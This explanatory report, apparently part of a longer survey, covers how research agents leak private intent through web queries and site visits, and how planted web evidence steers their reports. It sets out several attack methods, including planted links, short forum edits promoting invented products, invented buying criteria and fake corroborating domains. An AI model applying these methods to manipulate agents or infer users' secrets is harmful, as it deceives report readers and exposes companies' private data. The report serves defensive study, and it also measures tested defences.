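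Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, in two ways. Performance training rewarded it for searching in the right place and choosing the right documents. Privacy-aware training kept those rewards and added a penalty for queries that revealed private information. They tested each version on 344 chains of questions about a company that had not appeared in training, and counted a chain as solved only if every answer was correct.

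| Version of Qwen3-4B | Chains solved | Privacy leakage | Intent leakage | Answer leakage | Full-information leakage | Web queries per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 51.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% | 3.8 |
| After performance training | 59.3% | 51.8% | 63.5% | 28.5% | 17.1% | 7.4 |
| After privacy-aware training | 58.1% | 6.5% | 24.2% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 5.1 |

Training the agent for performance made it more accurate but also made it leak much more private information, so a company that chose between these versions on accuracy alone would pick the one that leaks most. The trained model sent almost twice as many web queries, which gave the observer more to combine.

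The privacy-aware version kept nearly all the improvement in accuracy and still searched the web more often than the untrained model. Its training mainly changed the content of the queries. The share that named the company fell from 42.9 percent before training to 16.8 percent, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3 to 5.3 percent. This version answered web questions about as accurately as the performance-trained one, which means that much of the private detail had not been helping the agent find the right page.

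Results from other models support this. Among six models without the special training, privacy leakage ranged from 9.7 percent for Gemma4-31B to 42.9 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. Gemma4-31B also solved the most chains, 63.6 percent, so an agent can perform well without leaking more than weaker agents do.

An agent can also have a low leakage rate because it barely works. Before training, the smaller Gemma-3-4B leaked in 0.7 percent of runs, but it made about one web query for every three chains and solved only 7.4 percent of the chains. Privacy-aware training raised its success to 18.9 percent and its leakage to 3.7 percent. Training for performance alone raised leakage to 18.8 percent.

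### How the privacy penalty works

The agent sends one batch of web queries in each round of planning. During training, a classifier estimates the probability that a set of queries leaks private information. Let *w* be the new batch, *E* the earlier batches from the current and previous questions, and *P* the classifier's estimate. Estimates below the threshold *τ* = 0.5 have no effect on training.

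- Direct penalty = max(0, *P*(*w*) − *τ*)
- Mosaic penalty = max(0, *P*(*E* + *w*) − max(*P*(*E*), *τ*))

The direct penalty applies when the new batch of queries is revealing by itself. The mosaic penalty measures how much more the queries reveal once the new batch is added to the earlier ones. Training subtracts the larger penalty from the agent's reward.

Suppose a new batch of queries scores 0.3 alone, the earlier queries score 0.4, and all of them together score 0.9. The direct penalty is zero because 0.3 is below the threshold. The mosaic penalty is 0.9 minus the larger of 0.4 and 0.5, so the agent loses 0.4. A filter that scored the two sets separately would have passed both.

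If the earlier queries had already scored 0.9, the new batch would have added nothing and the mosaic penalty would have been zero. The penalty therefore applies to the batch that reveals the secret, not to every search that follows.

Neither penalty can exceed 0.5, whereas the agent earns a reward of 1.25 for a search that finds the right document. A revealing search that succeeds still earns more reward than no search, but a discreet search that finds the same document earns the most. This may explain why the agent learned to rephrase its queries instead of stopping its web searches.

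Gurung and colleagues found that the two penalties reduced privacy leakage more together than either did alone. Leakage was 15.1 percent with only the direct penalty, 14.5 percent when they penalised only what a batch added in combination with others, and 6.5 percent with both.

On test data, the classifier caught 76 percent of leaking sets, and 62.5 percent of the sets it flagged were real leaks. It had learned from the judgements of StepFun-3.5-Flash, the same model that played the observer and marked the results in the main test, so the agent might have learned to hide secrets from that model in particular.

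To check this, the researchers used Opus 4.7, a stronger model from Anthropic, as observer and judge on 100 of the test chains. It detected privacy leakage in 52.0 percent of runs before training, 75.7 percent after performance training and 14.3 percent after privacy-aware training. These rates are higher than those measured with StepFun, but the order is the same, so the benefit of privacy-aware training doesn't depend on one judge.

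Intent was much harder to hide. Opus identified what the privacy-aware agent was researching in 75.7 percent of runs, compared with 96.3 percent before training. Opus tends to give higher marks for intent than StepFun does, so these rates may be somewhat inflated. Even so, this training is likely to help much less when a company needs to hide the subject of its research, not just the figures.

Gurung and colleagues trained only models with up to seven billion parameters, ran each kind of training once per model, and tested short factual answers instead of long reports. They also gave the observer a complete list of queries from a single task. A search company might see only some of an agent's queries, or see them mixed with those of other users, which would make the secrets harder to infer.

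### Privacy prompts and name redaction

Telling an agent to be discreet takes much less work than retraining it. Gurung and colleagues added a prompt explaining how searches can leak private information and instructing the agent to avoid this. For untrained Qwen3-4B, the prompt reduced privacy leakage from 34.0 to 25.5 percent, but the share of chains solved also fell, from 48.7 to 44.5 percent. The agent seems to have leaked less mainly because it searched the web less.

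The effect of the privacy prompt varied a great deal between models. Leakage from Gemma4-31B fell from 9.7 to 1.9 percent, with a small loss of accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B leaked less and solved more chains. StepFun-3.5-Flash leaked at almost the same rate with or without the prompt, as did Qwen3-4B after performance training. A company can't assume that a privacy prompt works until it has tested the prompt on the model it uses.

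Name redaction worked more consistently. A program outside the model removes certain words from each web query before it is sent. One version removes the company's name and any other names or similar details the agent has seen in internal documents. A stricter version removes every name it recognises, whether private or not.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Redaction | Chains solved | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
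| Before training | None | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Before training | Names from internal documents | 48.8% | 11.6% |
| Before training | All names | 42.5% | 3.8% |
| After privacy-aware training | None | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| After privacy-aware training | Names from internal documents | 57.5% | 2.0% |
| After privacy-aware training | All names | 52.6% | 1.1% |

On the untrained model, removing names from internal documents cut leakage by about two thirds without reducing accuracy. Stricter redaction cut leakage further but lowered accuracy, probably because the agent needs some public names to find the right page. In the supplier review, the agent could hardly investigate the valve maker without naming it. Redaction could keep the unannounced machine out of the search, but the search company would still learn that someone was checking that supplier.

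### What website names reveal

An observer can learn a lot without seeing any queries. Even when a connection is encrypted, the network operator can usually see the website's name, because the computer sends that name when it looks up the site's address and again when it connects. The operator can't read the page or the search text.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tested what such an observer could infer. Research agents are easier to study than human readers because they visit many related sites in a short time, around 70 to 140 per question. An agent looking into reproductive health, for example, may open clinics, support forums and medical sites one after another. The list of sites gives the observer a good idea of the question, even if they can't read any of the pages.

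The researchers ran agents on questions from public test collections and recorded which sites the agents visited. They then showed a language model five example questions, each with its list of sites, and asked it to guess the question behind a new list. They tested this on 20 new questions from each of three collections.

A guess could count as a close match without repeating the user's words. For example, if the user had asked for a comparison of visas for remote workers in Italy and Spain, a guess about work visas in southern Europe would qualify. A language model scored each guess from 0 to 1 on several measures. In the main test, on an open-source agent called GPT Researcher, guesses averaged 0.77 for the purpose of the question and 0.735 for the kind of information sought. The claim that the attack recovers over 73 percent of a prompt's functional and domain content is based on these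 averages.

The 73 percent figure is a score, not the share of words the observer recovered or questions it identified. The score for matching the specific subject was lower, at 0.52. Results were similar on one of the other two collections, but on the third the observer scored only 0.585 for purpose and 0.615 for information. Some of the score comes from vague guesses that would partly fit many questions. When the observer saw just 2 percent of the sites, it still scored 0.345 for purpose and 0.41 for information.

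Most of the performance came from the site names. Adding the time of each visit did not consistently improve the scores. Using full web addresses, which a network observer normally can't see, raised the main scores to about 0.81.

### Personal traits from a week of research

Jeong and colleagues also tried to infer traits of the person asking. They used invented people, each with 32 recorded traits such as age, religion and political views, and had a language model write questions these people might ask. An agent researched three to five questions in each of seven sessions, to represent a week of use. Another model then guessed the traits from the sites the agent had visited.

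For one invented person, it guessed 19 of the 32 traits with a score above 0.7. For most of the others, it guessed 12 to 14 traits that well, and with only three sessions it usually guessed 6 to 10. An observer who can link several days of traffic to the same person therefore learns much more than one who sees a single session.

Health insurance, veteran status and employment were among the easiest traits to infer, with scores from 0.88 to 0.98. Some of these scores may be high mainly because the traits are easy to guess without the websites. Most people are not veterans, for example, so a model that always guessed "no" would usually be right. The researchers had also worked five of each person's traits into the questions, directly or through hints. The other traits generally scored lower, but many were still above 0.5.

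Real users might reveal less because they do not write questions to express a profile, or more because they use an agent for longer than a week. The experiment doesn't determine which, but it shows that questions about different subjects can together describe the person who asked them.

### Decoy questions and fewer websites

Jeong and colleagues tried to confuse the observer with decoys. For each real question, the agent also researched invented questions on related subjects and threw the results away. Five decoys lowered the score for purpose from 0.77 to 0.565 and the score for the kind of information from 0.735 to 0.59. The researchers report that defences reduced the attack's effectiveness by an average of 29 percent across their tests.

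Decoys did less to protect personal traits. Decoys designed to suggest a different kind of person lowered the median score by 24.3 percent for work-related traits and by 8.1 percent for demographic traits, but did not change it for habits and behaviour. Each decoy also requires another round of research, which takes more time and network capacity. Running five decoys per question would be expensive for a company that pays for every search, and would protect it only partially.

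Visiting fewer distinctive sites may work better. An agent can often get the same information from a large general site, such as Wikipedia, that people visit for many reasons. When Jeong and colleagues cut the sites to 10 percent of the original number, the score for purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.61. A language model gave the reports almost the same grade as before, 8.54 instead of 8.55. At 2 percent, the grade fell to 7.65.

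This suggests that many visits add little to a report but give the observer another clue. But a grader that judges how useful a report seems may not notice that an obscure source is missing, even if that source would have changed the conclusion. For example, in a supplier review, a small local newspaper might be the only source that reported an accident at the factory.

### Local and cloud agents

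People often run an agent on their own computer or server to protect their privacy. If the language model also runs there, no AI provider receives the question or the internal documents. But the agent opens websites through the user's internet connection, so the internet provider or whoever runs the office network can see the names of those sites.

A cloud agent opens websites from the AI company's servers. The user's internet provider sees only an encrypted connection to the AI company, which receives the question and everything the agent reads. This keeps the user's research private from the network operator, but it also makes theft harder for a company's security staff to see. In the ShadowLeak attack, for example, the traffic never passed through the victim's company network.

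| Who is watching | With a local agent | With a cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Internet provider or office network | Names of visited sites, with times and amounts of data | Times and amounts of data sent to and from the AI provider |
| Search company | The text of the queries, from the user's connection or search account | The text of the queries, from the AI provider's systems |
| A visited website | Requests from the user's connection | Requests from the AI provider's servers |
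| AI provider | Nothing, if the model also runs locally | The question, the documents and the report |

A "local" agent runs on the user's own machine but may still send its text to a commercial model elsewhere. In the main test by Jeong and colleagues, the agent used a GPT-4 model from OpenAI, so both the network operator and OpenAI could learn about the question. Replacing GPT-4 with open models made little difference to the attack, because the agent still visited revealing sites. The score for purpose fell only from 0.77 to 0.735.

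The study assumed that users had no VPN and did not encrypt their address lookups. A VPN sends all traffic through an encrypted connection to another company. This would hide the site names from the internet provider, but the VPN company could then see them. Encrypting address lookups would help only in part, because the site's name can still be visible when the connection opens. There is a technical fix for this too, but the study did not test it.

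Encrypted traffic can still reveal which cloud agent someone is using. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) monitored only the timing and volume of data between users and cloud agents. Tasks such as searching the web and creating an image produced different patterns. A classifier could tell 50 specialised agents apart with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines the share of a system's guesses that are right with the share of correct items it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

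The agents a person uses can hint at their job. Somebody who often uses an agent for diagnosing diseases is more likely to be a doctor than a programmer. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and used their system to predict the three most likely groups for each user. These three included the right group for 73.9 percent of simulated users in jobs with high exposure to language models, and for 69.1 percent of 49 real participants. If the groups were equally common, three random guesses would include the right one 25 percent of the time.

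A person's likely occupation is much less specific than the subject of a particular question, which a network operator can learn from a local agent. The method also depends on people using several specialised agents, so it would reveal little about the staff of a company where everyone uses the same general research product.

Running an agent locally helps a company that mainly distrusts AI providers, but it can hurt one that mainly worries about its network operator. The search company can read the queries whether the agent runs locally or on an AI provider's servers.

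### Newer models and commercial agents

Jeong and colleagues also tried their attack on OpenAI's deep research agent, using five questions. The attack scored 0.68 for purpose and 0.72 for the kind of information. They included the agent as a benchmark, since a local network observer would not see the websites it visits. Five questions are too few to compare it reliably with other agents.

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on agents that used GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The attack reached an F1 score of 0.73 on single questions but only 0.08 on conversations with several turns. The 0.73 score measures whether the attack identified a broad group, not how closely it reconstructed a prompt, so it does not confirm the original 73 percent. The 0.08 score suggests that the attack fails when a question depends on earlier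 parts of a conversation. Liang and colleagues ran the attack only to compare it with their own method, so they may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors would have.

The paper's method uses a planted link to lead the agent to a website the attacker controls. The attacker can then infer what the agent is looking for from the pages it chooses there, even if the agent sends no private text. This method reached an F1 score of 0.89 for the concepts in single questions and 0.80 for users' personal profiles. An older kind of attack, which told the same agents to send out a secret, succeeded in only 0.38 percent of cases. Newer models may have become good at refusing suspicious orders, but their ordinary choices can still reveal what they are looking for.

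The high scores partly reflect favourable conditions. The researchers used trial runs to find pages that the agents tended to open early, then planted links on about 2,600 of them. A real attacker would have to get a link onto a page that the victim's agent happens to visit. The scores also exclude the 6 percent of single questions and 17 percent of conversation turns that produced no usable trail.

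Four existing defences, including one that tracks where private data goes, lowered the scores by no more than 0.03. Liang and colleagues had more success when they made the agent download a fixed number of pages without regard to the user's private information, then choose between them on its own system. This hid the agent's choice from the website, and both scores fell to 0.39.

Website owners may also be able to tell which agent product is visiting. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the timing of requests from several web agents. ChatGPT's agent paused for irregular and sometimes long periods, Claude's sent requests quickly and steadily, and Gemini's sent them slowly but regularly. These patterns identify the product, not the user, but they could help an observer separate an agent's visits from ordinary traffic before trying to interpret them.

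None of these studies measured how often a finished commercial research product puts facts from a company's private files into its web searches. Gurung and colleagues tested that behaviour with open models and a simplified agent, while Liang and colleagues tested newer commercial models with public questions and invented user profiles. To measure the rate for the product it uses, a company would have to plant harmless, recognisable facts in test files and check whether they appear in the agent's queries, which it can do only if the provider shows those queries. Microsoft publishes examples of prompts alongside the Bing queries Copilot generates from them, but a few examples can't show what happens over a long research task.

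## How planted evidence changes a report's conclusions

An outsider can choose the conclusion of a research agent's report by publishing or editing some of the pages the agent reads. This is called evidence poisoning. It works without hidden instructions because the agent draws its conclusions from what it reads, so an agent can ignore every such instruction, protect the user's data and still deliver the outsider's conclusion.

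The agent treats planted evidence as information, whereas in prompt injection it mistakes a stranger's text for an order. If the user asks about valves and a stranger's page contains information about valves, the agent takes it into account, as it should. A defence that separates instructions from data won't catch planted evidence, because it contains no instructions. The planted text can even be true. Luo and colleagues describe an attack, Lazy Grounding, in which true but distracting evidence lowered the accuracy of search agents by 5.9 percentage points on average.

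An agent that resists hidden instructions may still accept false information. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) added one unreliable website to genuine search results in 300 test cases. One of the agents they tested was a deep-research agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Hidden instructions succeeded against it in 9.4 percent of the runs that tested them, and misinformation succeeded in 77.2 percent.

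Evidence poisoning has also worked outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026, in which investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices. The investigation involved chatbots rather than research agents, but companies have an obvious reason to try the same with both. Marketers already practise generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing web pages so that AI systems find and recommend them. Much of this is ordinary advertising, and no sharp line separates it from manipulation.

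### Retrieved, cited, believed or decisive

Suppose a rival of the valve maker publishes a page falsely claiming that the valve maker's products fail early. The agent may retrieve the page and ignore it. It may cite the page, perhaps as one side of a disagreement. It may repeat the claim as fact. Or the claim may change the report's conclusion, so that the agent recommends the rival.

Studies of evidence poisoning often report only one or two of these results, and readers can easily mistake a high rate of retrieval or citation for a high rate of changed conclusions. In one test by Luo and colleagues, the agent cited planted advertising in at least 99 percent of its reports but made the advertised product its top recommendation in no more than 6 percent.

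### Thirteen words on a forum page

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that the dozens of queries an agent writes during a task often lead to the same few pages. This helps an attacker, who can't see the queries, choose which page to tamper with. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and local restaurants, to three open-source research agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where the public writes the content, most often Reddit. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

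The attack, called WARP, adds a short recommendation to one of these popular pages. The page already appears in search results, so the attacker doesn't need to get a new page into them. The attacker also doesn't need to know the user's exact question, because the same page comes up for many questions on the topic.

The researchers wrote a program that sat between the agent and the search engine. When the agent's own search returned the chosen page, the program added about 13 words to the short extract that search engines show under each result. These words promoted an invented product or business. The researchers did not edit any real websites.

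| Agent | Page retrieved | Page cited | Invented name in the report | Invented name in the report, if the page was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

Across all runs in the paper, the agents cited the page in 34 to 61 percent of reports and included the invented name in 22 to 37 percent. The abstract gives a citation rate of 38 to 51 percent, which Luo and colleagues repeat in their survey. In the detailed results, however, those figures are the share of reports that included the invented name, counting only runs in which the agent found the page.

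A report may mention an invented product without recommending it. One report presented an invented dating app as the top choice for divorced men over 50, while another only listed an invented cryptocurrency among newer options. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the invented product came first. Their study is therefore good evidence that a small edit can get into a report, but weaker evidence that it can determine the report's conclusion.

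How often planted evidence appears in a report also depends on the subject. When the agents had retrieved the page, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45 to 100 percent of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30 percent. The researchers suspect that language models are more sceptical of an unknown currency than of an unknown towing service. For weight-loss supplements, the agents never retrieved the chosen page, because few public discussion pages came up repeatedly.

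The main test makes the attack somewhat easier than it would be in practice, because a real forum comment might not appear in the search engine's extract. In a second test, the researchers therefore added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, in up to three threads per topic. The added text made up less than 4 percent of what the agents retrieved, but the invented name appeared in 18 to 31 percent of all reports.

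The researchers chose their target pages after watching the same agents answer the same questions. A real attacker could only approximate that selection. Moderators might also delete a planted comment before a search engine picks it up. On the other hand, the researchers put their text at the end of each thread, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. A real attacker could try to get a comment closer to the top.

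#### The supplement test

After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements reported that people were already planting content to influence AI answers. Zhang and colleagues then tested Co-STORM with 460 questions adapted from posts on such forums. The US drug regulator has not approved most of the substances in these questions.

The agent retrieved the planted text in 99 of the 460 runs and cited it in its internal notes in 97. The final report named a nonexistent compound in 46 runs, which is 10 percent of the total and less than half of the runs in which the agent retrieved the text. The overall rate is lower than in the main test mainly because the questions were more varied, so the same pages came up less often.

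#### What is known about commercial products

Zhang and colleagues did not carry out a complete attack on any commercial product. OpenAI and Google run the searches on their own servers, so outside researchers can't alter the results before they reach the agent. The only alternative was to put false information on the public web, which the team considered unethical.

In Gemini Deep Research's reports, 12.1 percent of the 5,157 citations led to sites where the public can contribute, and the same pages often came up for related questions. For OpenAI's agent, only three of 748 citations (0.4 percent) led to such sites. This suggests that Google's agent may be more exposed to planted text, but an agent can also use a page without citing it, and neither figure measures how an agent would react to such text.

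#### Filters and blocked sites

Software that looks for unnatural writing did not reliably detect the planted text. The planted text was slightly more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so a filter that removed the least fluent passages would have deleted real people's comments first. Comparing the finished reports didn't help either, because a manipulated report closely resembled the one the agent wrote without the attack.

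Blocking eight sites that accept public contributions stopped this version of the attack. The quality of Co-STORM's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, a smaller loss than the paper's warnings might suggest. But a language model gave these grades, and the researchers think the grades mostly reflect how well the report reads. The grades may not reflect the loss of customers' first-hand accounts, which can be the main reason to consult a forum.

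### One bad page among good ones

Dong and colleagues tested 17 language models with one unreliable website mixed into real search results. GPT-4.1-mini produced an undesirable outcome in 90.5 percent of runs when it worked from the results of one search, and in 57.4 percent with the deep-research design, which can search again after reading. The safest combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a search tool, did so in 4.6 percent of runs.

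These rates cover five kinds of harm, including advertising, biased answers, misinformation and hidden instructions. The researchers kept only cases in which a weaker agent had already failed, so the rates are higher than a random sample of bad websites would produce. The comparison between designs is more informative than any one rate.

The bad page succeeded less often when the agent searched more. It succeeded in 49.9 percent of runs when a simpler agent had to use exactly three searches, and in 36.7 percent when that agent had to use nine. With the same number of searches, the page succeeded less often against the simpler agent than against the deep-research design, so the benefit seems to come mainly from reading more sources, not from a more elaborate system.

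This result is encouraging for research agents, which search a lot, but it concerns one bad page whose claims other pages can contradict. An attacker can avoid contradiction by writing about a subject that no other page covers.

### An invented buying criterion

Luo and colleagues call their version of this attack agenda seeding. The attacker introduces a new standard for judging products and publishes "test results" in which the chosen product does well on it, rather than arguing that the product is the best. The power station example described earlier comes from their experiment of 3,520 research runs.

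#### The set-up

The researchers built a small artificial web covering 20 kinds of consumer product, from robot vacuums to electric cargo bikes. For each kind, they invented five models and scored them on four criteria that a buyer might find in any review. One model led on three of the four and was therefore the correct recommendation. The attacker wanted the agent to recommend the third-place model.

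Because all the products were fictional, the agent could not rely on anything it had learned in training. A language model wrote 18 harmless pages about each kind of product, including reviews, forum threads and buying guides. A second version of the artificial web had only six harmless pages about the kind of product the agent was researching, to represent a subject that few people write about.

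After three rounds of searching, the agent ranked the five products and named a top pick. The researchers ran the agent with Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, and gave the attacker three pages on three websites.

They compared three ways of using those pages. In direct promotion, the pages praised the attacker's product as the best overall. The second added a sentence telling AI assistants to recommend it. In agenda seeding, a buying guide repeated the usual recommendations but said that reviewers overlooked an important measure, which the researchers had made up. The other two pages explained the measure and reported that the attacker's product scored far better on it than the rest.

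#### The result

The table gives the share of runs in which each product came first, with 100 runs behind every figure.

| Attack | Many harmless pages: attacker's product first | Many harmless pages: correct product first | Few harmless pages: attacker's product first | Few harmless pages: correct product first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Direct promotion | 0% | 98% | 6% | 93% |
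| Promotion with a hidden instruction | 5% | 94% | 1% | 98% |
| Invented criterion | 16% | 80% | 28% | 64% |

Direct promotion failed because it contradicted the other sources. The agent read and cited the advertising, then sided with the many pages that preferred another product. The invented criterion didn't conflict with any source, because honest reviewers had never heard of it and so couldn't have called it unimportant. The only evidence about the criterion came from the attacker, and at least 96 percent of the reports mentioned it.

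In the supplier review, the valve maker could try this with an invented measure of seal wear. The purchasing manager never asked about seal wear, but the report might compare all the suppliers on it, and the committee would probably see the extra comparison as a sign of thorough research.

With few harmless pages, the attack succeeded in 47.5 percent of runs with Qwen, 30 percent with Kimi and 7.5 percent with DeepSeek. Every DeepSeek report mentioned the invented measure, but it rarely affected the ranking. A test that only checked whether the measure appeared in the report would have wrongly rated DeepSeek as the most vulnerable of the three models.

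These rates don't carry over to commercial products. The artificial search engine ranked pages with BM25, a standard formula based mainly on matching words, and had only a few hundred pages to choose from. The agent read one or more planted pages in at least 99 percent of runs. On the real web, the attacker's pages would compete with millions of others, and many would never reach the agent. WARP offers one way around this, since an attacker could mention the invented criterion on a page that agents already read, but no study has tested the two methods together.

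### Early pages and later searches

A planted page found early can also change what the agent researches next. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with GPT Researcher, the open-source agent from the network-traffic study. The agent runs a first search before dividing the question into smaller tasks. If a planted page appears in that search, the agent may create a task based on the page's argument. Searching for that task then brings up more of the attacker's pages, which the agent treats as support for the argument.

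The researchers wrote five documents for each of 25 questions. In each document, they argued from an uncontroversial starting point to a false or slanted claim, and they built later documents on the conclusions of earlier ones. With all five in the pool of web results, the attack scored 26.4 percent.

This score is not the share of reports that the attacker managed to corrupt. It measures how much of an average report agrees with the planted documents. A language model picks out 30 claims from the report and decides which ones match a planted claim. Each claim also has a weight from 4, for a simple fact, to 8, for a statement that frames the whole subject:

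Score = total weight of the matching claims ÷ total weight of all 30 claims

Suppose a report contains 20 simple facts, each with a weight of 4, and 10 framing statements, each with a weight of 8. If five of the framing statements match the planted documents, the matching claims weigh 5 × 8 = 40 out of a total of 20 × 4 + 10 × 8 = 160. The score is therefore 25 percent, although only one claim in six matches. The researchers chose the weights themselves and have not tested whether they reflect what persuades readers.

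More rounds of research did not steadily raise the score, but they changed how the planted material looked. It tended to appear as an obvious slant after one round, but after several rounds of summarising, the agent presented more of it as plain fact, which a reader would find harder to notice.

In Luo and colleagues' agenda seeding experiment, the agent searched for the invented measure by name in 72 percent of runs with many harmless pages and 88 percent of runs with few. When the researchers limited Qwen and DeepSeek to one round of searching, the attacker's product came first in 6.2 percent of runs, down from 12.5 percent.

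But in the version with few harmless pages, the agent found the pages about the invented measure during the first round of searches in 82 percent of runs, using ordinary queries about the product. Follow-up searches strengthen the attack when many harmless pages cover the subject, but an attacker whose pages appear in the first results may not need them.

### Why cross-checking fails

An agent can compare sources, as a careful researcher does, and this works well when the sources are independent. Suppose that one in five writers gets a certain fact wrong. If three writers work independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If one person wrote all three pages, the chance is still 20 percent.

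An agent that finds three websites making the same claim often can't tell whether they are independent or were all planted by one attacker. An attacker can register a few new domains cheaply and use a language model to write each page in a different style. Planted pages are hardest to detect when the subject is obscure. There may be only a handful of independent pages about a small foreign valve maker, for example, so a few planted ones could easily become the majority.

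Bi and colleagues tested how agents respond when false evidence seems to have support. They gave ten agents shopping questions and a collection of 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted pages promoting invented brands. They presented the same false claim about each brand in three ways. The simplest version just stated the claim. The second put it inside a natural-looking guide or ranking, and the third also included ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback that seemed to confirm it.

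The agents became worse at recognising planted evidence as unreliable when other sources seemed to support it. The researchers call this the corroboration trap. Checking more sources can make an agent more confident in a false claim if the attacker has planted those sources too.

The study also tracked whether agents recovered after accepting a false claim. The researchers counted a recovery only if the agent looked for independent evidence, found some, and left the invented brand out of its final recommendations. A prompt that urged caution made the agents check more often, but the checks rarely led to a recovery. An agent that checks a claim may therefore be no more reliable than one that doesn't, unless the check can change its answer.

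Agents that could search endorsed fewer invented brands than models that received all the pages at once, but they were not consistently better at recognising bad evidence. A correct recommendation is therefore only weak evidence that the agent detected the attack, and the same agent might fail if the planted pages were slightly more prominent.

### Four defences against an invented criterion

Luo and colleagues tested four defences against agenda seeding. Each figure in the table combines results from Qwen and DeepSeek and is based on 160 runs.

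| Defence | Correct product first, without an attack | Attacker's product first, during an attack | Correct product first, during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Scan pages for instructions | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Drop searches that stray from the question | 100% | 20.0% | 75.0% |
| Tell the agent to verify its sources | 86.2% | 8.8% | 66.2% |
| Mark evidence that traces back to one site | 100% | 15.0% | 78.1% |

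#### Scanning for instructions

A language model read each new page and discarded any that contained instructions to an AI system. It caught every page with a hidden instruction and removed no harmless ones. But it let through every page about the invented criterion, because none contained an instruction. The scan increased the amount of text the models processed by about 69 percent, so a company would pay considerably more and get no protection against this attack.

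#### Staying close to the question

Another defence compared each follow-up search with the user's original question and dropped searches that seemed too different. Searches for the invented measure were somewhat less similar to the question than normal searches, but the two groups overlapped. The filter removed 39.2 percent of searches for the measure and 9.1 percent of normal ones. The attacker's product came first as often as before, partly because the agent had often found the planted pages in the first round.

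Pan and colleagues had reported much better results with a similar defence, which reduced their score from 38.5 to 18.3 percent on ten questions and made the reports more useful. But their method reminded the agent of the original question while it wrote new searches, whereas Luo and colleagues deleted searches afterwards. The studies also used different attacks, so the poor result in the table is not a failed replication of the earlier one. A reminder might still help against attacks that pull the research away from its subject. It is less likely to work against an invented buying criterion, since comparing products on another measure looks like part of the task.

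#### Telling the agent to verify

The only defence that greatly weakened the attack was a prompt that told the agent to compare sources and to distrust measures and rankings that only a few sources or promotional pages reported. With Kimi, which the researchers tested separately in 20 runs, the attacker's success rate fell from 30 percent to zero.

The prompt also lowered the share of correct recommendations when there was no attack, from 100 to 86.2 percent overall and to 76.2 percent for DeepSeek alone. Most of this drop came from runs in which the agent declined to name a top pick. During an attack, it declined in 22.5 percent of runs and chose both the attacker's product and the correct product less often.

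Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how common attacks are. If one task in ten faced this attack, then at the rates in the table, the prompt would prevent about one manipulated recommendation per hundred tasks and lose about 13 correct ones. A purchasing committee may prefer no recommendation to a wrong one, especially for an expensive contract. For everyday questions, users would probably find the caution annoying and turn the prompt off.

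The prompt may also perform worse against other attacks, because its warning about unfamiliar measures closely matched this one. Dong and colleagues found that a more general reminder about unreliable websites had little effect. A separate model that removed suspicious pages before the agent read them cut the attack's success rate by roughly half, although it detected only 44.2 percent of the bad pages. The same model, GPT-4.1-mini, could identify some sources as unreliable when that was its only task, but it often relied on such sources when answering a user's question.

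#### Marking evidence from one site

Luo and colleagues designed the last defence themselves. When the agent searches for a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far, a program marks the pages the search returns. The agent may read these pages but must not let them determine its conclusion. Pages found by searching for a concept will naturally mention it, so they don't independently confirm that it matters.

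This defence prevented 8 of the 32 manipulated recommendations and lost no correct answers when there was no attack. But it took effect in only 21.2 percent of attacked runs, because the agent often found the invented measure on more than one site in the first round.

The researchers then let the attacker respond by mentioning the measure in buying guides on two websites. The attacker's product came first in 18.8 percent of runs without the defence and 17.5 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One more website was enough to make a single source look like two. The researchers suggest, but haven't yet tested, examining who owns each site, how its pages have changed and when a concept first appeared, which would be harder to fake than a count of websites.

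### Correct citations to poisoned pages

Citation checking can catch a report that misrepresents its sources. A person or program opens the cited page and passes the citation if the page supports the claim.

A citation to a poisoned page passes this check because the page does contain the claim. If someone carried out WARP on the real web, the citation could link to a genuine Reddit thread with the planted recommendation among real people's posts. A reader who trusted the thread because of its long history would also be trusting the planted comment. Luo and colleagues call this citation laundering.

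Fact-checking would catch some of these cases but might miss an invented criterion. A product might do well on an unusual measure its maker devised. Even if the test results were honest and the citation accurate, the recommendation would be wrong if the measure had nothing to do with what the buyer needed. To catch this, someone would have to ask why the report used that measure and who first proposed it.

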